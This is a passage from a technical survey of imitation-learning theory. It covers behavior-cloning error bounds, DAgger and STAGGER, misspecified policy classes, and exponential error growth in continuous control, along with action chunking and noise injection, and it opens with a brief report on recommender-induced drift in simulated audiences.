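Some of this drift would occur under any recommender, because the simulation builds it in. A more accurate recommender might also cause more drift because it is better at finding articles people like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal accuracy. The networks trained with selection caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that the incentive increases drift only when a network is fairly accurate.

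Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the drift when combined with selection, and it mainly slowed learning when used without selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the simulated audiences developed differently, so the best recommendation in one copy was no longer the best in another. In the two small tests, the copies could differ only in the previous move or in whether one number was random. On the news site, each copy's audience kept changing with the articles it had seen, so the drift that context swapping was supposed to prevent also made the copies too different for swapping to work.

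## 2020 to 2025: whether quadratic growth is unavoidable

The quadratic theorem takes the training error $\varepsilon$ as given, so it doesn't show how far a cloned policy will fall short of the expert after training on, say, a thousand recorded runs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* bounds this shortfall for problems with a finite number of states $S$. With $n$ recorded runs of $T$ steps from a deterministic expert, the cloned policy's total reward is at most about $ST^2/n$ below the expert's, and no other method can guarantee a smaller gap, even if it can query the expert.

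In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a bound for cloning that has no $T^2$ term and, for some tasks, doesn't depend on $T$ at all. Both this bound and the quadratic one are correct, because they make different assumptions about whether the expert may follow a new rule at every step.

### When every state has to be memorized

In the 2020 setting, knowing the expert's action in one state does not help predict its action in any other. The expert may also act differently in the same state at different steps. The cloned policy copies the expert's recorded action for a given state and step if there is one, and guesses otherwise.

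Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. All $n$ recordings miss that state at that step with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the state adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the learner's chance of having to guess. This product is at most about $0.37/n$, because the expert seldom visits a rare state and the recordings almost certainly include a common one. Adding up over all states gives a training error of at most $0.37\,S/n$. Multiplying this by $T^2$, as in the quadratic theorem, gives the upper limit.

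To show that no method can do better, the paper constructs a world in which the recordings always miss some states. As long as the learner takes the expert's action, the world draws a fresh state at every step. Most draws give the same common state, but some give rare states, each with probability $1/(n+1)$. A wrong action leads to an inescapable bad state with a cost of 1 at every remaining step.

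In an example with ten rare states, two actions and 9,999 recordings, the learner has a 0.00037 chance at each step of being in a state that the recordings don't cover at that step, and there it guesses wrong half the time. Its expected loss is 0.92 over 100 steps and 3.65 over 200 steps, almost four times as much. The formula $ST^2/n$ gives 12 for 100 steps because it describes how the loss grows and leaves out the constant. Even thousands of recordings leave gaps in this example, whereas one recording was enough to copy the expert perfectly in the fork example from 2010.

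Asking the expert doesn't help in this environment. A learner can ask only about states it reaches, and after one wrong action it is stuck in the bad state for the rest of the run. It learns the most by following the expert's answers to the end, which produces the same data as a recording of the expert. DAgger therefore can't improve on cloning in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues add that the limit is the same even if the expert is optimal.

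### Knowing the dynamics or being able to recover

The limit is lower if the learner knows the dynamics, because it can then calculate where its actions lead. For this case, the 2020 paper introduces MIMIC-MD, which splits the recordings into two halves. In every state that the first half covers, the method copies the expert. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that, in runs that pass through those states, states and actions occur as often as they do in the second half.

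This reduces the worst-case loss to about $ST^{3/2}/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't recover from a mistake, whereas one that knows them can plan a way back to familiar states. They also prove that MIMIC-MD runs in polynomial time and that no method can improve on the exponent $3/2$ in problems with three or more states. In two-state problems, the loss grows only linearly in $T$.

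A learner that doesn't know the dynamics may still be able to practice in a simulator. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, one network learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, while the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows linearly with the effective horizon instead of with its square. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for cloning.

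The 2020 example is also harsh because even the expert can't leave the bad state. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues study problems where recovering from a mistake adds only a small loss $u$. They prove that an interactive learner can reduce its loss to about $uST/n$, while a learner with only recordings may still lose $ST^2/n$. The expert could leave the bad state but never enters it, so the recordings don't show how. When an interactive learner enters it by mistake, the expert can show it how to leave.

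| What the learner has | Worst-case loss (without constants and logarithms) | Effect of doubling $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | $ST^2/n$ | × 4 |
| Recordings, with a small recovery cost | $ST^2/n$ | × 4 |
| Answers from the expert | $ST^2/n$ | × 4 |
| Answers from the expert, with recovery cost $u$ | $uST/n$ | × 2 |
| Recordings and the dynamics | $ST^{3/2}/n$ | × 2.8 |

### Treating a whole run as one example

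All these rates increase with the number of states, which is a problem for policies that work from camera images, since almost every image is new. Foster, Block and Misra instead let the learner choose from any finite class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the expert. They train it with log loss. For a recorded run in which the expert took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the total log loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;=\;-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

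Let $P_\pi(o)$ be the probability of a whole run $o$ when $\pi$ acts. It equals the product on the right times the probabilities of the starting state and of each change of state, which depend on the world and not on the policy. The policy with the lowest total log loss therefore also makes the recorded runs most probable. In this sense, cloning estimates the distribution of whole runs, although the learner never learns the dynamics.

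The error of this estimate is the *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_{o}\Big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no runs in common.

### Why the horizon drops out

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $q$ be the chance that the learner $\hat\pi$, acting alone, departs from the expert's choice at least once in a run. Let $R$ be the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs. If the learner never departs from the expert's choices, it does exactly what the expert would have done, and otherwise it loses at most $R$. Therefore

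$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+R\,q .$$

Recordings of the expert can be used to estimate $q$, though not the number of mistakes the learner makes in its own runs. If the expert acts and the learner's choice is only recorded at each step, the chance that they differ at least once in the run is again $q$. As in the proof of the quadratic theorem, it makes no difference which of them is acting until they first disagree, and after that the run already counts as a disagreement.

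To put this in symbols, let $w(o)$ be the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions in a run $o$. The learner produces one of the expert's runs with probability $P_{\pi^*}(o)\,w(o)$. The chance of complete agreement is then

$$1-q=\sum_o P_{\pi^*}(o)\,w(o),$$

and this sum is the same whoever acts. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so

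$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi^*})=2-2\sum_oP_{\pi^*}(o)\sqrt{w(o)}\;\ge\;2-2\sqrt{1-q}\;\ge\;q .$$

A small Hellinger distance therefore guarantees a small $q$.

It remains to show that enough recordings make the distance small, which is easiest when every policy in the class is deterministic. Training then selects a policy that matches all $n$ recorded runs from beginning to end. A policy with disagreement chance $q$ passes this test with probability $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nq}$. With $|\Pi|$ policies in the class, the chance that any policy with $q$ above $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ passes is at most $\delta$. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound because each run counts as a single example that the policy either matches or doesn't.

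For policies that give probabilities, a similar argument shows that $D_{\mathrm H}^2$ is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate this result and build on it. The bound that Foster, Block and Misra give for the cost has a larger constant than the steps above would yield:

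$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In a task with 1,000 steps and a loss of up to 1 per step, $T=R=1{,}000$. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 17.5 and the limit is 14, or 1.4% of the worst possible loss. The older method limits the error per step to $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, about 0.0017, then multiplies by $T^2$. This gives a limit of 1,681, which is useless because the total loss can't exceed 1,000.

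The new bound is consistent with the quadratic theorem. A policy with an error of $\varepsilon$ per step can have a $q$ as high as $T\varepsilon$, and therefore a loss as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. But training with log loss wouldn't select the bad policy in the fork example, which took the wrong branch one time in ten. Every recorded run is 90% as likely under that policy as under the expert's, so the expert's policy has a lower log loss after a single recording.

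The proof depends on exact matches between actions. A steering angle that is off by a hundredth of a degree counts as a disagreement, so $q$ is close to 1 for almost any policy with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### One rule or a thousand

The 2020 and 2024 results are consistent once we count the policies the learner can choose from. If the learner uses the same learned parameters at every step, which is called *parameter sharing*, the number of policies does not depend on the length of the run. If it must choose a separate rule for each step from $M$ possibilities, there are $M^T$ policies, and the logarithm of that number in the bound grows in proportion to $T$.

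The table gives the bound in each case, without constants and with $\ell=\log M$.

| | Whole run costs at most 1 ($R=1$) | Each step costs up to 1 ($R=T$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every step | $\ell/n$ | $T\ell/n$ |
| Separate rule for each step | $T\ell/n$ | $T^2\ell/n$ |

The 2020 result belongs in the bottom right cell. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $A^S$ possible rules for each step, so $\ell=S\log A$ and the bound is $ST^2\log A/n$. This matches the earlier rate apart from the factor $\log A$. In the numerical example above, the bottom row gives no useful bound, because a thousand separate rules would raise the limit from 14 to about 11,000, far above the maximum loss of 1,000.

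Sharing also removes the gaps in the 2020 example. If the expert takes the same action in a rare state at every step, the 9,999 recordings of 100 steps give the learner almost a million chances to see each rare state. The chance of missing one completely is about $4\times10^{-44}$. An opponent could make the states rarer, but the worst-case loss would then grow only in proportion to $T$. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* had already reported this effect in 2021 for experts that follow a linear rule with $d$ parameters. The loss is about $dT^2/n$ if the parameters can change at every step and $dT/n$ if they stay the same.

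Neural network policies normally use the same parameters throughout a run, so the top row fits them better. But taken literally, the bound is too loose to be useful for them. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ policies, and the bound falls below the maximum loss only after about 89 million recorded runs. Finer measures of class size may give smaller numbers. Longer tasks can also require more complicated policies. If a longer drive includes roundabouts and tunnels, the class may have to be larger to contain the expert, and the bound then grows with the horizon.

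### Two games of length

Foster, Block and Misra tested the effect of the horizon in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider. They recorded trained experts for different numbers of steps and cloned them with log loss. The performance gap between clone and expert did not grow noticeably with the number of steps on either task.

The clones had the same network architecture as their experts, so the policy class contained the expert by design. Spencer and colleagues had earlier placed the walking benchmarks in their easy regime for much the same reason. The experiments therefore support the theorem under the conditions it assumes, but don't show that a longer horizon is harmless in real driving.

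In a third experiment, a small language model learned to write sequences of correctly nested brackets, and longer sequences did lead to larger losses. Foster, Block and Misra attributed this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger $\log|\Pi|$ in the bound.

### Counting runs or counting labels

If cloning can achieve a loss that grows only linearly with the horizon $T$, the benefit of an interactive expert is less clear. Foster, Block and Misra proved that when the loss at each step can be as large as 1, no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a total loss below the order of $T/n$ from $n$ runs. Cloning reaches this rate when it uses one rule shared across all steps.

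Letting a learner question an expert may not reduce the number of runs it needs, even when the recovery cost is small. In a world with two states, for example, each run might start in one state and stay there whatever the learner does. One of the states is rare, with probability $1/n$, and there one of two actions adds 1 to the loss at every step. With probability 0.37, none of the $n$ runs starts in the rare state, so the learner never gets to ask about it. It then guesses wrong half the time, which makes its overall expected loss about $0.18\,T/n$. The recovery cost is only 1, because an expert who took over would stop the loss immediately.

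But in this world, one label from a run in the rare state teaches the learner as much as a recording with a thousand labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labeled states instead of runs. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per run:

1. Run the current policy and pick one of the states it visited at random.
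2. Ask the expert for the right action in that state.
3. Update the policy immediately and start a new run.

With $m$ labels and a deterministic expert in the class, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example with $T=1{,}000$ and a million policies, suppose that $u=1$. STAGGER then reaches the limit of 14 with about 1,400 labels, while the 10,000 recordings contain ten million pairs of states and actions.

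A requested label usually costs more than a recorded pair. Li and Zhang conclude that STAGGER has the better guarantee if the ratio of these costs is well below $R/u$, which is 1,000 here. If even the expert can't undo a mistake, $R/u$ is about 1 and STAGGER loses this advantage. They also treat the learner's own runs as free, although STAGGER needs a separate run for each label and the runs early in training use poor policies.

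STAGGER was tested on four simulated robots in runs of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels as behavior cloning, it matched or beat cloning on several tasks. The gains were smaller for the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, where cloning was easier.

### Recordings first, questions later

Engineers often already have recordings and can also ask an expert for more labels. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then runs STAGGER on the rest. They prove that its guarantee is not much worse than that of the better of the two methods alone, and they construct a problem in which it does far better than either method alone.

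In this problem, an expert walks along the edge of a cliff and sometimes steps onto a safe slope beside it. A wrong action on the edge is fatal. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a walker who doesn't know the way out stays for the rest of the run. Each method on its own has a weakness:

- *Cloning* learns the edge quickly, but the expert rarely visits the slope and never makes the mistake that leads to the rest area. The clone goes wrong on some unfamiliar part of the slope and gets stuck.
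- *STAGGER from scratch* keeps falling off the edge, so it collects labels there very slowly.

WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from the recordings. When it reaches the rest area by mistake, it requests an expert label that shows the way out. It can then recover from mistakes on the slope, so it doesn't need to learn the entire slope. With $S$ states, it matches the expert after about $S/T$ recordings and a constant number of labels. Cloning can still lose an amount of order $T$ after a number of recordings proportional to $S$, and so can STAGGER after a number of labels proportional to $ST$.

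In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and runs of 100 steps, cloning did poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER learned much faster than both other methods when it started with 800 recorded pairs. With only 200, it first had to learn more of the edge. The amount of recorded data also mattered on the four simulated bodies. When each requested label was counted as two recorded pairs, a suitable mix of the two did better than either alone.

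### Experts that act at random

With a deterministic expert and one shared rule, the number of recordings needed for a given loss grows in proportion to $T$. An expert that acts at random can require far more. Suppose the road forks at the start of a run, and one branch adds a loss of 1 at each of the next 1,000 steps while the other adds none. The expert takes each branch with some fixed probability. The learner has no information about which branch adds the loss, so it tries to match the expert's probabilities.

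With 10,000 recordings of an expert who chooses evenly, the learner's estimate of the probability is typically off by about 0.005, which changes the expected cost by 5. If the run were twice as long, the same error would change the cost by 10. Bringing that back to 5 would mean halving the error, which takes four times as many recordings. Asking the expert to choose again adds only one more random choice to the data.

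In general, the extra cost is at most $R$ times the Hellinger distance itself, not its square. The results above then give

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

For $T=R=1{,}000$, a million policies and 10,000 recordings, this limit is 58, or 14 if the expert is deterministic. Reducing it to 10 would take about 336,000 recordings, or about 14,000 with a deterministic expert. If the loss at each step can be as high as 1, the number of recordings needed for a given total loss grows with $T^2$, even though the learner uses the same rule at every step.

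For random experts, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves a bound of about $ST^2\log n/n$ on the average loss of a learner that copies the frequencies of the expert's actions. The average is over all the sets of recordings the learner might have received. This bound falls roughly as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$, but it allows errors from different sets of recordings to cancel. At the fork, the learner is as likely to take the worse branch too rarely as too often, so its average loss is zero. An engineer with only one set of recordings can't rely on this canceling.

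### When no policy in the class matches the expert

The 2024 bound also assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the expert. This may not hold when a small network has to copy a large one, or when the expert has information that the learner lacks. Rohatgi and colleagues study how much worse the learned policy can be than the best policy in the class in such cases.

Two policies illustrate the danger. Runs have 1,000 steps, and one run in a thousand takes place in fog. Policy A matches the expert in clear weather but gives the expert's action only 1% probability at every step in fog. Every run starts at a fork, where policy B gives the correct action 2% probability. If it takes the wrong road, it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. Policy B matches the expert at every later step of the recordings, because the expert never takes the wrong road.

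| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per recorded step | 0.00099 | 0.00098 |
| Average log loss per recorded run | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Extra cost in use, out of 1,000 | At most 1 | 980 |

With unlimited recordings, cloning selects policy B, because log loss penalizes A a thousand times in each foggy run but B only once in each run. Counting wrong actions has the same flaw. If the class also contained the expert's policy, that policy would have a log loss of zero and training would select it instead.

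Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the cloned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert can be about $T$ times that of the best policy in the class. The ratio can be even larger if policies may give some actions zero probability, because a policy's log loss becomes infinite if the expert takes such an action in even one training run. When a small network copies a large one whose probabilities are available, engineers can avoid this by mixing a tiny share of the large network's probabilities into the small one's during training.

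The factor of $T$ is harder to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it can occur with any method that trains a separate rule for each step by adding up losses over the steps, including some interactive methods such as forward training. In their proof's example, though, the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$, so even $T$ times that amount is negligible for long runs. They leave open whether the factor can also occur with every such method when the distance is larger.

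The *ρ-estimator* avoids the factor by comparing policies on whole runs. For each pair of policies, it takes the ratio of a run's probabilities under the two and converts it into a score between −1 and 1. A foggy run can then count against policy A only once, and A wins easily because it does better in the other 999 of every thousand runs. The recordings therefore contain enough information to choose well. But the method has to find the policy that loses by the least to its strongest rival, which is impractical for large classes of policies.

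Efficient algorithms may be unable to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a simple sequence model that gives each possible next symbol a probability based on a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the factor from growing as some power of $T$. With only two symbols, they can reduce it from $T$ to $T/K$ for any constant $K$, but a larger $K$ requires more computation.

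Interaction with the expert is also easier to justify when the policy class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that when the class contains the expert, the expert is the best policy in it, so it makes sense to improve the learner on the expert's states. Otherwise, the best available policy may spend its time in different states. Spencer and colleagues give an example in which the expert can undo any mistake in one step, but cloning can still have a loss of order $T^2\varepsilon$, while DAgger's loss is of order $T\varepsilon$.

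## 2025 to 2026: exponential growth in continuous control

The 2024 log-loss bound relies on exact matches between actions, which a learner almost never achieves when the actions are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates this with a simple problem. A learner must predict an unknown function on the numbers from 0 to 1 after seeing its exact value at $n$ random points. The function never rises or falls more steeply than 45 degrees. With a thousand points, the learner can predict other values with a typical error of about a thousandth. But in the worst case, its chance of predicting a value exactly is zero, however large $n$ is.

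The training error $\varepsilon$ is 1 for such a learner, so the quadratic theorem's bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless. Theorists who study continuous control therefore measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and ask whether small distances stay small.

### Stable systems

Suppose a system's state is a single number that changes according to $s_{t+1}=0.9\,s_t+a_t$. If two copies start 1 apart and receive the same actions, the gap between them is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.015 after forty. An action that is off by 0.1 changes the next state by 0.1, the one after that by 0.09, and so on, and these changes add up to 1 over all later steps.

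A system is *exponentially stable* if the effects of disturbances die out in this way. Formally, there must be constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that any two runs, with states $s_t$ and $s'_t$ and actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$, satisfy

$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\|+\sum_{i=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-i}\,\|a_i-a'_i\| .$$

In the example, $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$. A system that meets this condition by itself is *open-loop stable*. It is *closed-loop stable* under a policy if it meets the condition while the policy reacts to the state. In that case, $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are disturbances added to the policy's actions. The system $s_{t+1}=2s_t+a_t$ is unstable by itself, but an expert who chooses $a_t=-1.5\,s_t$ halves every deviation at each step. Closed-loop stability under the expert is similar to a small recovery cost.

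A learner can destabilize a stable system. Suppose the expert keeps the first system at zero by always choosing $a_t=0$. The recordings contain only the state 0, so a learner that chooses $a_t=0.3\,s_t$ fits them perfectly. Under this learner, the state follows $s_{t+1}=1.2\,s_t$, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1.5 in forty steps.

The learner could avoid the danger here by doing nothing. But in their 2025 paper, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie constructed problems in which every smooth way of copying the expert is dangerous.

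### Two systems with the same recordings

Their construction uses a state with two parts, $x$ and $y$, and an action with two parts, $a_x$ and $a_y$. The table shows the construction for one value of its adjustable parameter.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.2x+0.3y+a_x$ | $-0.95x+0.3y+a_x$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.3x+0.6y+a_y$ | $0.6y+a_y$ |
| Expert's $a_x$ | $-1.2x-0.3y$ | $0.95x-0.3y$ |
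| Expert's $a_y$ | $0.3x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are open-loop stable, and each is closed-loop stable under its own expert. The recorded runs near zero all have $x=0$. In these runs, both experts choose $a_x=-0.3y$ and $a_y=0$, which keeps $x$ at zero and multiplies $y$ by 0.6 at each step. The recordings are the same for both systems, so the learner cannot use them to identify which system it faces, no matter how many it has.

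Near zero, a smooth learner that copies this behavior must choose roughly $a_x=kx-0.3y$ for some number $k$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.2+k$ in system 1 and by $k-0.95$ in system 2. The two factors always differ by 2.15, so at least one has a magnitude of 1.075 or more. With the best compromise, $k=-0.125$, a deviation grows 18-fold in forty steps in either system. Copying the wrong system's expert multiplies the deviation's size by 2.15 at every step.

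Both systems would stay stable if the learner did nothing. In system 1, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's action of $-0.3y$ cancels this stabilizing pull, so a learner that copies the action cancels it too. But a learner that does nothing fails to imitate the expert.

The full construction also needs something to push $x$ away from zero. Half of the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the learner can only approximate the expert's action because it is a complicated function of the state. The learner's small error there moves $x$ slightly away from zero at the next step, and the feedback then amplifies this deviation.

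### The lower bounds

The main theorem concerns policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call *simple*. Such a policy looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds is the same everywhere. An ordinary network trained on squared error fits this description if it is smooth. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the training error that a suitable method can reach with $n$ recordings, up to a constant. Then for every method that produces simple policies, there is a problem in the family with

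$$\text{execution error}\;\ge\;c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^{2}}\Big\},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the policy's average action changes with the state, $M$ limits how fast that slope changes, and $c$ doesn't depend on $n$ or $T$. The dynamics are stable in every problem in the family, both by themselves and under the expert.

The factor $1.05^T$ is about 7 for 40 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, offsetting 100 additional steps takes 131 times as many recordings. The second term in the minimum is a ceiling, because a learner can depart from the expert's behavior to keep the system stable. A companion theorem shows that errors of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, so the average isn't due to a few extreme runs.

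The bound holds however the method uses the recordings. It covers reinforcement learning from fixed data, even if the learner knows the costs, but not methods that interact further with the system. The bound also requires that the learner not know the dynamics, because a learner that knew them could restrict its search to policies that keep the system stable.

For systems that are unstable by themselves, the bound is of order $\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,1\}$, even when the expert keeps the system stable. No policy avoids it, including policies that are random, abrupt or able to remember the whole run. The proof requires the number of state variables to grow slowly with the horizon. For $T=40$ it requires 36, far fewer than a simulated humanoid has.

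The recordings in these proofs contain too little variety. In the two-system example, a single recorded state with $x\ne0$ would reveal which expert is acting. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are *well spread*. Roughly, this means that at every step after the first, the states have a probability density without sharp changes, apart from a small share near the edges. The execution error is then at most proportional to $T$ times the training error, plus a term for the edges. This holds for smooth policies even if the system is unstable without the expert. However, a careful driver's recordings are not spread out this way.

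### Policies that hedge

For stable systems, the lower bound leaves room for policies that aren't simple. Take the system $s_{t+1}=\pm1.2\,s_t+a_t$, where the sign is fixed but the learner doesn't know it. A smooth policy that looks only at the current state lets deviations grow by a factor of at least 1.2 per step for one of the two signs. Other policies do better:

- *Alternating* between $a=1.2s$ and $a=-1.2s$ brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it exactly. The wrong one multiplies it by 2.4 first.
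- *Choosing at random* between the same two actions halves the chance, at each step, that the state is still away from zero. In the unlucky runs, the deviation keeps growing by a factor of 2.4.
- *Remembering* the first step reveals the sign, and the policy can then cancel the state every time.

Two popular designs for robot policies have some of these features. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several passes through a network, so the kind of randomness in its actions can depend on the state. *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and executing them without checking the state in between. Roboticists usually justified both designs by the variety in human demonstrations, but the experts in these proofs are deterministic.

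Simchowitz and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation of their stable construction, where the expert's $x$ should remain at zero. Plain cloning drifted quickly. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time drifted less, and chunks of 4 and 8 actions reduced the drift further and avoided exponential growth. In one training run of the plain network, the drift increased while the error on held-out recordings fell.

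Random actions caused more drift at first but less than any learned policy in the long run, because the system settles by itself. Random actions don't imitate the expert, so the comparison measures stability, not the quality of the imitation.

### Long enough to settle

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turned the observation about chunks into a theorem in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Their explanation is that a stable system has time to settle while the policy isn't reacting to it.

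For example, suppose the true system is $s_{t+1}=0.9\,s_t+a_t$, but the learner that chooses $a=0.3s$ plans with the incorrect model $s_{t+1}=-0.9\,s_t+a_t$, which fits recordings of the state 0 equally well. Under this model, each step multiplies a deviation by −0.6, so from a deviation of 1 the learner plans the actions 0.3, −0.18, 0.108 and so on. If it executes only the first action and then plans again, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step. If it executes chunks of eight planned actions before observing the state again, the deviation shrinks to 0.51 by the end of the first chunk. After forty steps, the deviation is about 1,470 with the first method and 0.036 with the second.

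The theorem applies to open-loop stable systems and to learners whose plans would be stable under their own model of the system, even if that model is wrong. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared error of a run is at most a constant times the squared training error, where the constant doesn't depend on $T$. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the other constants. The policy must execute each chunk without replanning, not just predict it.

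To test this, Zhang and colleagues used Tool Hang, a simulated robot-arm task that requires precise insertion. The expert was a deterministic policy with access to the full state, which ruled out varied demonstrations and hidden information, two common explanations for the benefit of chunking. With 100 expert runs as training data, executing slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer sequences made much less difference. The arm's low-level controller moves it toward a target position, so small errors in the target die out.

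HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and action chunking made behavior cloning far worse there because a falling robot needs a correction before the chunk ends.

### Noise in theory

For systems that are unstable by themselves, the $2^T$ bound rules out any remedy that uses only recordings of undisturbed expert runs. The recordings themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple version of the noise injection that DART introduced in 2017. In half of the runs, the expert acts normally. In the other half, random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs every action, but the recording stores the action the expert intended. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the learner's squared errors satisfy

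$$\text{execution error}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\times\text{training error on the mixed data}.$$

Noise can prevent exponential growth because, like the learner's mistakes, it enters the system through the actions. It pushes the state furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the clearest corrections where the learner needs them most. The earlier theorem required data that spread in every direction, but that isn't necessary here.

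The undisturbed runs also matter because noise shifts the robot's average position on a curved path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that no amount of data removes. With both kinds of run, the noise can be as large as the system's smoothness allows. Unlike DART, this method collects all its data at once.

On HalfCheetah, cloning did about as well as DAgger and DART when the noise was large enough. Storing the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance. These experts were neural networks, which noise doesn't distract as it can distract people. Zhang and colleagues note that uniform noise may not suit very dexterous tasks.

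### Chunks against delays

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It compares chunking with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but uses the observation from $k$ steps earlier.

Their theorem assumes something weaker than stability, namely that a gap between two states doesn't grow by itself and that a difference in actions adds at most its own size to the gap. It also assumes that policies are smooth enough that their actions in two states differ by no more than the gap between those states. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error in predicting the expert's actions, and $g$ the current gap between the learner's state and the expert's.

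A policy that looks at the current state chooses an action at most $g+\varepsilon$ away from the expert's. The next gap is therefore at most $2g+\varepsilon$, and after $T$ steps the gap can reach $(2^T-1)\,\varepsilon$. With chunks of $k$ actions, all $k$ actions depend on the state at the start of the chunk. Each adds at most $g+\varepsilon$, so the gap at the end of the chunk is at most

$$g+k\,(g+\varepsilon)=(k+1)\,g+k\varepsilon .$$

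A run has $T/k$ chunks, and the final gap is at most $\big((k+1)^{T/k}-1\big)\,\varepsilon$. For $T=40$ and $k=8$, the two growth factors are

$$2^{40}\approx1.1\times10^{12}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 9^{5}=59{,}049 .$$

The policy that looks at every state would need an error below about one in a trillion to keep the gap below 1. For the policy that acts in chunks, an error of one in 59,000 is enough. But the error must be this small for all eight actions in a chunk, and actions further ahead can be harder to predict.

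The delayed policy has the same limit. During any stretch of $k$ steps, it too reacts only to states from before the stretch, when the gap was smaller. But it makes a new decision at every step, so the improvement can't come from making fewer decisions, which roboticists had often assumed was the cause. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that chunking can't beat the rate $(k+1)^{T/k}$ in the worst case under these assumptions. This is compatible with the horizon-free result of Zhang and colleagues, which applies to systems that shrink gaps by themselves.

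Real robot arms may be far from either worst case. If each action is a target position that the arm reaches almost immediately, the next state is roughly the action itself. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues report growth of order $T^2$ without chunks or delays and $T^2/k$ with them, which gives 1,600 and 200 in the example.

The comparison used two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, Libero and Robomimic. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for each row. With "random delay", the policy picks a new delay at random for every action.

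| Tasks | Current state only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
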